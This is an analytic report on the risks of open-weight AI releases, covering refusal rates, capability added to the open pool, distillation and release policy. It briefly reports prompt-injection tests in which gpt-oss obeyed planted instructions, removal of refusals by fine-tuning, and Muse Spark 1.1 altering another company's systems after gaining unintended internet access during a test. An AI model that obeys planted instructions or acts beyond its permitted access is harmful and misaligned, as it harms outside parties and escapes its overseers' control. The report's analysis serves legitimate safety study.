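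GLM-5.2 usually declined the 30 cyber requests that CAISI wrote to state a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but it helped when asked to build an exploit for a known flaw with no sign of bad intent. gpt-oss behaved in much the same way, working through every hacking exercise that OpenAI set it. An attacker who describes the job as ordinary security work might therefore get help from either model. Switching from GLM-5.2 to gpt-oss would then matter mainly because gpt-oss is less capable at hacking.

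The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. Comparisons between closed and open models need care, however, because CAISI ran its refusal tests on closed models with their public classifiers and on open models with nothing added. The difference in results therefore reflects both better-trained refusals and outside filters, and a downloaded copy of gpt-oss also lacks outside filters. CAISI warned that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Z.ai's own service. It also warned that its figures are a lower limit on misuse, because it used only prompts and did not test copies with refusals removed. The biology test measured whether the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

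CAISI's refusal tests included only closed American models, so its report cannot show how gpt-oss compares. Reflection's tests are more useful for this comparison because they included gpt-oss and gave every model the same requests. gpt-oss refused 21.1 percentage points more of the biological weapons requests than GLM-5.2 and 9.5 points more of the cyberattack requests. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it refused 34.6 and 32.4 points more, respectively. The benefit of switching to gpt-oss therefore depends heavily on which Chinese model the user gives up.

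Switching to a safety-tuned model could increase some risks. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an AI agent through planted emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When Reflection tested for the same weakness with a different method, gpt-oss obeyed planted instructions about a third of the time. It also gave in to persistent malicious users far more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro. A business that replaced GLM-5.2 with gpt-oss to be safer might get a model that declines more questions about pathogens but is easier for a stranger to trick into leaking customer data.

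Chinese developers are also working on safeguards. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. But in August it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* dates the release to 4 September and showed 410,100 downloads soon afterwards. If such precautions work, users will be safer but will gain less by switching to an American model.

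### Where the users of gpt-oss came from

Download counts for gpt-oss don't show what its users were using before. Some may have switched from DeepSeek, in which case they now use a model that refuses more. Others may have switched from ChatGPT and are no longer subject to its classifiers and monitoring. Still others may never have used a language model for the same work.

A developer who adopts a safety-tuned model may also keep using her other models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 50% used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. So about 63% of those who used open models (50 out of 79) also used closed ones. Many probably run several open models too, and choose by task. For example, a developer could process invoices with gpt-oss and use DeepSeek for refused requests. The share of users on gpt-oss would then rise, but harmful requests would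 get the same answers as before.

Price, rather than refusals, may explain the growth of Chinese models. 凤凰网科技 lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $50. Demand from researchers is another possible explanation, since three times as many papers at the latest round of the main machine-learning conferences used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. When Mozilla asked developers about the difficulties of using open models, the most common answer was the cost of computing, at 27%, followed by security, privacy or compliance, at 26%.

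Gpt-oss may have diverted some users from Qwen even though Qwen kept growing, since Qwen might have grown faster without it. The clearest change in the OpenRouter data is the collapse in use of Llama, a family with trained refusals, as Chinese models took over. Lambert and Brand place the collapse after the release of Llama 4 and point out that people who use open models generally pick the best one available. On that reading, users left Llama for reasons that had little to do with safeguards, and better safeguards alone would not bring them back. A safety-tuned model would have to be competitive on quality, and it would need regular releases to stay competitive.

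### An example with 1,000 users

The number of users who adopt a safety-tuned model can exceed the number it protects, because some use it without its safeguards. Suppose 1,000 users leave a closed service, 300 of them choose a safety-tuned model, and 80% of those 300 keep its safeguards. At most 240 users are then better protected than they would have been with a less safeguarded model. The other 60 who chose it have removed the safeguards or downloaded a copy from which someone else had removed them.

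The figure is lower if the release itself tempted some people away from the closed service. Say that 100 of the 300 would have stayed if there had been no safety-tuned model to move to. Only 200 users have then been diverted from weaker models, and 160 of them keep the safeguards. Meanwhile, all 100 of the others have lost the closed service's filters and monitoring. In general, if N users leave, s is the share who choose the safety-tuned model, k the share of those who keep its safeguards, and c the share who would otherwise have stayed with the closed service, then:

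users better protected = N × s × k × (1 − c)

users worse protected = N × s × c

The two are equal when c = k / (1 + k), which is about 44% when k is 80%. In that case, if more than 44% of the model's new users would otherwise have stayed with the closed service, the release leaves more people with weaker protection than with stronger. This headcount gives every loss and gain the same weight, although it matters more when a would-be poisoner leaves ChatGPT's monitoring than when a novelist does.

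The 240 also overstates the effect on harmful requests, because the Chinese models refuse many of those too. If each of the 240 makes one harmful request, the effect is 240 times the difference between gpt-oss's refusal rate and each rival's in Reflection's tests, as the next table shows.

| Model they would otherwise have used | Extra refusals, cyberattacks | Extra refusals, biological weapons |
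|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 | 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 23 | 51 |
| Kimi K3 | 34 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 83 |

So 1,000 departures lead to 83 extra refusals in the best case here and four in the worst. Both figures are too high if users whom gpt-oss refuses then download DeepSeek anyway.

### What data would settle it

The missing information is what people would have used if the safety-tuned model had not existed. A service like OpenRouter could measure this with an experiment. After a closed model refused a request, the service would show half of the affected users a menu of alternatives that includes a safety-tuned open model, and the other half the same menu without it. It would count how many in each group moved to a less safeguarded model, stayed with the closed one or gave up. The difference between the groups would show how many users the safety-tuned model diverted from less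 safeguarded models and how many it drew out of the closed service, the two figures that were invented for the example. The study need not be large, since detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share making a particular choice, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about 1,400 refused users in each group.

Existing records could provide a rougher answer sooner. OpenRouter presumably knows which accounts relied on DeepSeek or Qwen in July 2025, and could check how many moved their work to gpt-oss after August, how many only added it, and how many had gone back by the end of the year. It could do the same for Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. It would have to track individual accounts, because monthly totals would look the same whether one user switched models or one left and a new one arrived.

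Neither method covers people who run models at home, so the practical option is to survey them. Mozilla already surveys more than 1,400 developers about which models they use and why they abandon open ones. It could also ask what they used before, whether a refusal prompted the change, and what they would choose if their current model were no longer available. Honest users would probably answer, and their answers would be enough to show whether the strategy works for security teams and novelists. People planning a crime would have strong reasons to lie or skip the survey, so their choices will remain the hardest to measure.

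## Do such releases add dangerous capability to the open pool?

A safety-tuned model diverts only the users who choose it, but anyone can download it on the day of release and remove the refusals. On the published evidence, the American releases of 2025 and 2026 have done little to raise the most dangerous abilities of open models, because Chinese developers had usually published something stronger already. The releases have probably added more capability for people who can run only a small model, but the usual way of judging a release leaves this out.

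### The best model an attacker can download

Developers usually estimate marginal risk by imagining an attacker who picks the best model available. Another release helps this attacker only if it beats every earlier open model, so for any one dangerous skill:

added capability = max(0, new model's score − best existing score)

If the best existing open model scores 70 on a test of dangerous capability, releasing a new model that scores 74 adds 4 points, while releasing one that scores 60 adds nothing. Both scores should come from versions that testers have fine-tuned for harm, since an attacker can fine-tune either model. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta did not publish such a comparison.

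Kimi K3 clearly increased the hacking capability available in open models. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model for hacking, scored 24%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

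The calculation has to cover each skill separately, because a model can be weaker overall and still lead on one skill. On Meta's six chemistry and biology tests, the closed Muse Spark of April 2026 would have added 5.4 points over Kimi K3 in protocol debugging, 1.7 in virology, 1.4 in hazardous chemistry knowledge and nothing on the other three. These figures are only a rough guide to Muse Spark Open, which is a later version.

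Small additions may also be due to chance. If Meta's protocol test has 108 questions, as OpenAI's does, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. Because the formula never gives a negative number, comparing two equally capable models on six noisy tests would typically show an apparent addition on about three.

### People with one graphics card

Not every attacker can run the best open model. Suppose it scores 70 but needs a server, while the best model that fits on one graphics card scores 45. A new small model that scores 60 adds nothing at the top, but it adds 15 points for someone with one card. The comparison should therefore be with the best model that the same hardware can run:

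added capability on given hardware = max(0, new model's score − best existing score on that hardware)

If 90% of would-be attackers had only one card, the average gain would be 13.5 points (0.9 × 15), where the simpler formula gives zero. But this average can overstate the added danger, because the 10% with servers may include most of the people capable of a serious attack. A higher test score also doesn't always mean more harm. If an attack requires a model that scores 65, people with one card will fail with a model that scores 60, just as they did with one that scored 45.

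The size of the largest models seems to limit who can misuse them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that misuse of the most capable open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They add that misuse takes less effort when a model is cheap to run. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2 and so benefits from the view that large open models are hard to misuse. But the reasoning is sound, and it implies that a small, efficient model needs its own assessment even when a larger one is already public.

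OpenAI's gpt-oss, a safety-tuned open-weight release, added little to the highest biology capability available from open models, because Qwen3 Thinking was already roughly level with it. But Qwen3's 235 billion parameters take up about 118 GB even at four bits each, too much for one 80 GB chip, while the larger of the two gpt-oss models fits on one. OpenAI's biology comparison included no open model of gpt-oss's size or smaller, so the gain for people with a single chip is unknown and could have been considerably larger.

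Meta published a comparison of Muse Glimmer with models of different sizes. Meta says Glimmer fits on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory after compression that lowers its accuracy by about 1%. Compared with the larger Kimi K3, it added nothing on any of the six chemistry and biology tests. Compared with the better of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, which are similar in size to Glimmer, it added 4.4 points in protocol debugging, 0.6 in hazardous biology knowledge and nothing on the other four. Glimmer therefore added a little capability for people whose hardware limits them to models of its size.

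The gain was larger in general tool use. Glimmer scored 75.5 on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of outside software, against 62.5 for Qwen3.6 and 54.2 for Gemma 4. That could help an attacker who wants an agent to carry out a long plan on a private machine. But for hacking, Qwen3.6 was probably already the better choice, since it scored 60.7 to Glimmer's 51.7 on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. The comparison is indirect because Meta ran no cybersecurity tests on Glimmer.

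Muse Spark Open does something similar for people with more money. Meta describes it as the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. Its 816 billion parameters would need about 1.6 TB at the usual two bytes per parameter, so the weights must be compressed to fit. A 3-trillion-parameter model, the class of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would need 1.5 TB even at four bits per parameter and would not fit. But any open model of about Muse Spark Open's size ought to run on the same two machines. Much of the change therefore comes from Apple's hardware, which also makes existing models easier to run.

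People without suitable hardware can also rent it or pay a company that hosts the model. At least seven companies offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. A host can screen requests and keep records, so the hardware limit matters most to someone who wants no other company involved.

#### The price of an attempt

Price has much the same effect as hardware. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack. The estimate is about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On shorter tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 $12.50.

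Someone with $85 could therefore make one attempt with Opus or 71 with DeepSeek. If each DeepSeek attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.99^71 = 0.51). Real attempts are less independent, and dozens of failures against a live network would attract attention. Still, a score based on the average attempt understates what a very cheap model offers someone who can keep trying. DeepSeek is already public, so a new American model would add to this danger only if it were cheaper, or better at a similar price.

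### Several small steps

Suppose the best open model scores 70, and each of the next five releases beats the last by 3 points. Each developer can truthfully call its addition small, but together the releases raise the best score to 85. If some attack becomes practical at 80, the fourth release makes it possible, even though it adds no more than the others. Wallace and colleagues warned about this cumulative effect when they tested gpt-oss.

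In cybersecurity, the recent advances in open models have come from Chinese developers. Kimi K3's gain over GLM-5.2 looks modest beside the leading American models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench with their outside safeguards switched off. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI had previously recorded that result only for closed models, and Kimi K3 reached it with an average gain of six steps. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. A well-run company would be a harder target, because the simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route through the network. Six more releases with gains like Kimi K3's would take open models past the leading American models' average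 on ExploitBench.

A developer can detect this accumulation by comparing its model with a fixed level of capability, or with the best open model on a fixed date. In the example, a limit of 10 points above the starting score would stop the fourth release, which takes the total to 12. Tse and colleagues recommend defining unacceptable outcomes in advance, along with early-warning levels that trigger extra precautions. They want those levels set lower for open models because most safeguards used on closed services are unavailable after release. They write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

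Each release may account for only part of the 15 points. If the five developers work independently and one withholds its model, the next release raises the best score by 6 points instead of 3, so withholding delays the increase only until then. With a new leading model every two months, the delay is about two months. It is longer if later models depend on the one withheld.

### Data and methods that later models reuse

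Developers also use open models to build other models. Suppose the best open model scores 70 on a test of dangerous capability and a new release scores 65, so the release adds nothing on the day it appears. Another developer then trains an open model on the release's answers, and that model scores 75 instead of the 72 it would otherwise have reached. The release has added 3 points to the open pool, but testing it before publication could not have detected them.

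Developers commonly use open models to help train other models. The card for Muse Glimmer lists two such uses as intended: generating training data for later models and judging other models' answers, which developers also do during training. Inkling's training data came partly from Kimi K2.5, so by publishing Kimi K2.5, Moonshot also helped an American competitor.

Inkling's use of that data probably did not make the open pool more dangerous, because anyone who downloaded Kimi K2.5 could already get whatever it could provide about weapons or hacking. Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling without its refusals are consistent with this. A developer could still build a model more capable than its sources by combining the strengths of several models or adding its own training. Using data from open models makes a large, unexpected jump in capability less likely, but the new model still needs to be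 tested.

A release can also spread methods, although gpt-oss revealed few that were new to competitors. With Muse Spark Open, Meta published faster low-level code that sped up the whole model by 3% on one AMD chip. This helps anyone who runs the model at scale but adds little to what an attacker can do. Reuse also helps defenders, as with the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers.

#### From Muse Spark to Muse Glimmer

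Distillation matters more when the source model is closed, because it can add abilities that the open pool lacked. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, whose weights it was keeping private. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* defines a "high risk" model as one that could substantially contribute to one of several specified threats, such as small groups with low or moderate skill succeeding at complex chemical or biological work. Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards probably met this definition.

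That judgement did not account for malicious fine-tuning, because Meta assumed users would have no access to the weights. Meta also left a full assessment of novel biological weapons for later deployments. So the April report offers little direct evidence about what somebody could do with the weights of Muse Spark or of a model trained to imitate it, except that Meta was already worried without any fine-tuning.

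Judging by the published scores, Glimmer seems to have inherited only part of Muse Spark's dangerous ability. It scored within 2 points of Muse Spark on hazardous biology knowledge and 3.4 points below it on work with human pathogens. The gap was 7.1 points in protocol debugging, 10.4 in hazardous chemistry knowledge, and nearly 13 in both virology and molecular biology. If Muse Spark had passed on unusual knowledge of weapons, Glimmer should have stood out among models of its size, but it trailed at least one of them on four of the six tests. Its clearest lead was in using tools, which Meta built it to do.

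This evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Google and Alibaba may have used their own larger models to train Gemma and Qwen, so these models of similar size are not a clean control group. Meta also gave only a rating, not scores, for Glimmer on the bottleneck tests that had contributed to its concern about Muse Spark. A better test would train two copies of a small model, one with Muse Spark's answers and one without, and fine-tune both for harm.

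What Glimmer inherited from Muse Spark has mattered less since October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open, because an attacker with enough hardware can now run a Muse Spark model instead of an imitation. Glimmer is still the more relevant release for someone with only one graphics card.

#### Distillation without the owner's consent

Outsiders can also train a model on answers they collect from a closed service. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but is much worse at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced cyberattacks, so answers collected from Fable would contain little of that material.

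The test results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The leading American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. But GLM-5.2 never reached it either, and Chinese models have trailed American ones in cyber ability since early 2025. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training for exploits. Thinking Machines proposes a related hypothesis, which it describes as an open question, that some dangerous abilities do not emerge unless a developer trains for them.

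If The Decoder is right, the safeguards on a closed service limit what other developers can copy as well as what users can ask. Publishing the weights removes that limit. A developer could strip the refusals from an open model, ask it for thousands of worked exploits and train another model on them. A safety-tuned release that is unusually good at hacking would then be a better source of dangerous training data than an equally capable closed model. None of the American releases seems to have been better at hacking than other open models, although Meta has published too little about Muse Spark Open to rule out that it was.

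The allegation also affects the case for withholding weights. If other developers can copy most of a closed model's general ability through its answers, keeping the weights private only delays the spread of that ability. The skills that the classifiers block from those answers would take longer to spread.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models indicates how much capability releasing a leading closed model could add to the open pool. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

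AISI measured how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind closed models by finding a closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. They matched at all four difficulty levels, from tasks for people with some technical background to tasks for experts. On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5.

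Two other estimates are similar. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, using 291 cyber tasks, put open models about 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Lyptus measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a human expert would need for them. It found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a 5.7-month lag means open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range for general performance, based on other organisations' data.

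| Estimate | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks completed | about 5.7 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| AISI, trends report | General performance | 4 to 8 months |

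The true delay in cyber ability may be a little shorter, because AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on long attacks suggest a longer delay, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. AISI gives the network simulations less weight because it has only a few and cannot always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

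A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much models improve in that time. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April between August and November. UK AISI cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict this. Kimi K3 was still far behind in July, and AISI and CAISI did not convert the model's results into months. Z.ai and Moonshot have released newer models since then, so the July estimate may already be out of date.

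These estimates are for the best open models, most of which need a server. The delay is presumably longer for someone with only one graphics card, and a small model like Glimmer could shorten it without changing AISI's figure.

During the delay, defenders can use closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A developer that published the weights of a model equal to the best closed one would eliminate that time, adding four to seven months of cybersecurity progress to the open pool at once. Meta's October release of Muse Spark Open was much less drastic, because the model ranked below the best open models in general ability. How far a release is above or below the best existing open model matters more than its age or its rank among its developer's models.

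### When stronger Chinese models are already available

Thinking Machines defended the release of Inkling by arguing that people could already download models at least as strong in dangerous fields, and that defenders were already facing them. This is the best argument that safety-tuned releases add little danger. An attacker who can get Kimi K3 gains nothing from a weaker American model, while a legitimate user might benefit from the American model's better safeguards.

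The argument holds when the existing model is at least as good at the dangerous skill and the attacker can run it. It applies well to Muse Glimmer for anyone whose server can run Kimi K3. Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3, so the model would still be available if Moonshot stopped publishing or a government banned new releases. Withholding a weaker American model would not take anything away from an attacker who already has a copy of Kimi K3.

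The argument that a release adds little dangerous capability because a stronger Chinese model is available is much weaker when that model does not exist yet. Even if a developer correctly expects its model to be matched in six months, publishing now gives attackers the capability six months earlier. Defenders cannot patch every system before a release they did not expect. The developer's forecast may also be wrong, particularly after a large advance that Chinese companies have not shown they can repeat.

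Chinese developers may also decide to publish models that are less capable in dangerous fields. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by filtering its training data, and the model scored 81% on the company's hacking test, lower than a similar unfiltered version. Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro were the best open model on that test, and an American company then published one that scored 88% and reliably refused harmful requests. Once somebody removed the refusals, the best score available from an open model would rise by 7 points. Moonshot would have shown that it could build a more dangerous model, but attackers would not have had that model because Moonshot chose not to release it.

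Chinese companies can use the same argument. If Meta justifies a release by pointing to Kimi K3, Moonshot can justify its next one by pointing to Muse Spark Open. Even if each comparison is accurate, the best open model can improve a few points at a time without any developer asking whether its overall capability has become too dangerous.

The argument most needs checking for Muse Spark Open. Its lower general ranking suggests that it added little overall, but the April scores don't rule out a lead in protocol debugging, the skill OpenAI treated as a novice's main obstacle in biology. Meta could settle much of this by fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the same way and publishing their scores on each dangerous skill. It could compare Glimmer the same way with other models that fit on one card.

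## Should a developer release, stage access or hold back?

Scores for each dangerous skill would show a developer how much its model adds to the open pool. To decide whether to publish, the developer also has to weigh that addition against what the release does for everyone else. Publishing a safety-tuned model does more good than harm if:

harm avoided among diverted users + other benefits > harm from added or easier capability

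This comparison should count only the difference that the release makes to benefits and harms. A business or an attacker content with Kimi K3 gains little from a weaker model. Other benefits include lower prices, data that stays on the user's machines, and safety research that requires the weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting. There is no common unit for comparing that benefit with the risk of a cyberattack.

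### Quantities nobody has measured

A developer can measure how often its model refuses and how well a fine-tuned copy does on dangerous tasks, but the developer does not know how many people with harmful aims would switch to the model, how often a harmful answer leads to actual harm, or how much a few extra points on a biology test raise the chance of an attack. An invented example shows how much the decision depends on these unknowns.

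Suppose diverted users receive 50 fewer harmful answers a month, and one such answer in 10,000 leads to a serious crime. The release then prevents 0.005 serious crimes a month. Suppose it also raises the monthly chance of a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as one of those crimes by 1 in 100,000. That is equivalent to 0.01 extra crimes a month, so the release causes twice as much harm as it prevents. If the increase is instead 1 in a million, which no benchmark can distinguish from 1 in 100,000, the release prevents five times as much harm as it causes.

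The added harm stops accumulating once somebody else publishes an equally capable open model, because attackers would have had the capability from then on anyway. If that happens after three months, the release adds 0.03 crimes in total under the more pessimistic assumption, while a year of use prevents 0.06. A developer's guess about when its rivals will catch up can therefore change the decision as much as a test result can.

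### What irreversibility changes

Because a developer can publish its weights later but can't take them back once they're out, it is worth giving up something to learn more before release. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 10 units, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody noticed, in which case publishing it would do 150 units of net harm instead.

| Choice | Expected value |
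|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 |
| Offer only a closed service, and withdraw it after a tenth of the damage | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5 |
| Offer monitored access first, which costs 2 units in delayed benefits and reveals the problem 80% of the time | 0.9 × 8 − 0.02 × 150 = 4.2 |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of revealing the problem | 0.9 × 8 − 0.05 × 150 = −0.3 |

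The closed service ranks first only because the example assumes it has the same benefits as open weights. It cannot provide those benefits to anyone who has to run the model in house. Monitored access is worth the delay only if it is likely to reveal the problem.

Waiting also risks letting users settle on Chinese models. That risk is probably modest for hosted use, since OpenRouter's customers have taken up a new model in large numbers within about a month. It is higher among companies that have fine-tuned a model and built products on it.

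Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, but this matters least when open models that run on the same hardware are already better at every dangerous skill. Those models cannot be recalled, so a mistake about the weaker one changes little, and its developer has little reason to wait. A developer whose model would outperform those open models at a dangerous skill has good reason to stage access. If that skill could help someone kill large numbers of people, the developer should keep the weights private.

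### Funding safer American models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. He argues that closed models cannot win over customers who want a cheaper model that they can modify and host themselves. If the United States stops competing in open-weight models, he argues, those customers around the world will use Chinese models, some of which are more dangerous. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly warns against rules that penalise open models.

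Hedlin thinks America is well placed to develop safeguards that users cannot easily strip out, because it leads in safety research and hosts an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also expects strong American open models to help diplomacy. If China alone had open models powerful enough to fall under a safety agreement, an American proposal for one could look like an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

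He proposes three measures:

- The government would promise a fixed sum to any American developer whose open model meets set criteria for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the company. Hedlin thinks this would need tens of billions of dollars.
- Federal agencies that benefit from customised, self-hosted models would favour secure American open models over closed ones.
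- The leading closed laboratories would sell American open-model developers the right to train on their models' answers.

Nobody now pays a developer extra for safeguards that last, and the promised payment could correct that if the safety criteria are well chosen. If the government tested only how often the released model refuses, it would be paying for refusals that outsiders can remove with a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. A better test would measure what the model can do after a fixed amount of hostile training. No developer has shown that it can pass a demanding version of that test, so the money might go unclaimed for years, or officials might weaken the test so that someone could win.

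Selling training rights could transfer dangerous skills from closed models to open ones. The seller would have to exclude answers about exploits and pathogens from the sale, and the buyer would still have to test the resulting model.

America could also share safety methods without publishing a powerful model, as has already happened with data filtering and open classifiers. It needs a competitive model of its own only to attract users, the part of the strategy with the least evidence.

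### The July letter

Jensen Huang promoted Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in July. The original version on Nvidia's website has 25 signatories. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 by early August, including OpenAI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that Google had also joined, even though it and OpenAI sell mostly closed models.

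The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They oppose a ban because they think attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The break-in at Hugging Face supports both arguments, since OpenAI's closed models carried it out and an open model helped to investigate it.

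Their comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When maintainers fix a flaw in an open-source program, everyone who installs the fix is protected. A developer can also release a new version of a model after somebody finds a way around its refusals, but attackers can keep using the old one.

The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but developers cannot recall published weights, so the harm may be demonstrated only after it is too late for them to act. The letter does endorse rigorous evaluation, and its objection to "premature restrictions" does not rule out tests before release.

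Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the field. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* predicts that an ecosystem with open models will find and fix vulnerabilities faster, and dismisses biosecurity researchers' worries as a misunderstanding of the risks. In software, a defender with a good model can find a flaw and repair it the same day. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the company's reply to the letter. The signatories' argument is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology.

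### Matching what Chinese models will do

David Sacks goes further, concluding from the same events that there is no reason to limit American models on "tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). His other example was a developer who said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after American models refused.

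His point about substitutes holds only for tasks that the Chinese model Kimi K3 does as well as American models. On those tasks, an attacker can get the same help from Kimi K3, so an American refusal mainly inconveniences honest people. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares leading models on finding known flaws and on the harder work of turning flaws into working attacks.

| Model | Finding known flaws (CyberGym, %) | Developing exploits (ExploitBench, %) | Exploits completed within six hours (ExploitGym, of 869) |
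|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 77.2 | 24.4 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 80.0 | 32.2 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 84.5 | 54.4 | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 83.8 | 78.0 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6 | 76.5 | 293 |

By August, refusing to look for known flaws denied an attacker very little, because GLM-5.3 found them as well as any American model in the table. Refusing to write exploits still mattered, because both closed models completed roughly twice as many as GLM-5.3. Sacks's rule would be sensible if American companies applied it to each skill separately and rechecked it whenever a new model came out.

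His rule also affects closed and open models differently. A closed provider that relaxes its refusals can still monitor and suspend accounts, but an open-weight model has only its built-in safeguards. If its developer sets them no stricter than DeepSeek's, the model might attract more users, but moving them from DeepSeek would prevent no harm. The developer of a safety-tuned model would do better to relax only the refusals that mostly drive legitimate users away.

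### Testing every capable model

Amodei has never supported a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests should come before release because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. He would use the results to judge whether an open model poses a higher risk, instead of assuming that it does.

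Tech Policy Press published a rebuttal to Amodei's point about withdrawal. A provider can revoke access only for its own customers, and the attackers he describes "were never customers". Most companies that publish leading open models are also outside the US government's reach.

The first part of that rebuttal is too strong. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers wanted to use the best closed models but held back because doing so could expose their methods and targets. If so, monitoring protected potential victims until GLM-5.2 gave attackers a capable agent that nobody could monitor. His account also implies that the first open model with a given ability causes most of the harm, and that a safety-tuned model released later causes much less.

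MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reported in August that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently left out open models. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 altered another company's internal systems after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access during a cybersecurity test. Meta was then preparing to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no sense in testing that version less rigorously merely because people could download it.

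A developer can test a version of an open model that has been trained for harmful tasks and no longer refuses requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones. His reply understates the difference between open and closed models, because a provider that hosts fine-tuning can see what its customers are doing.

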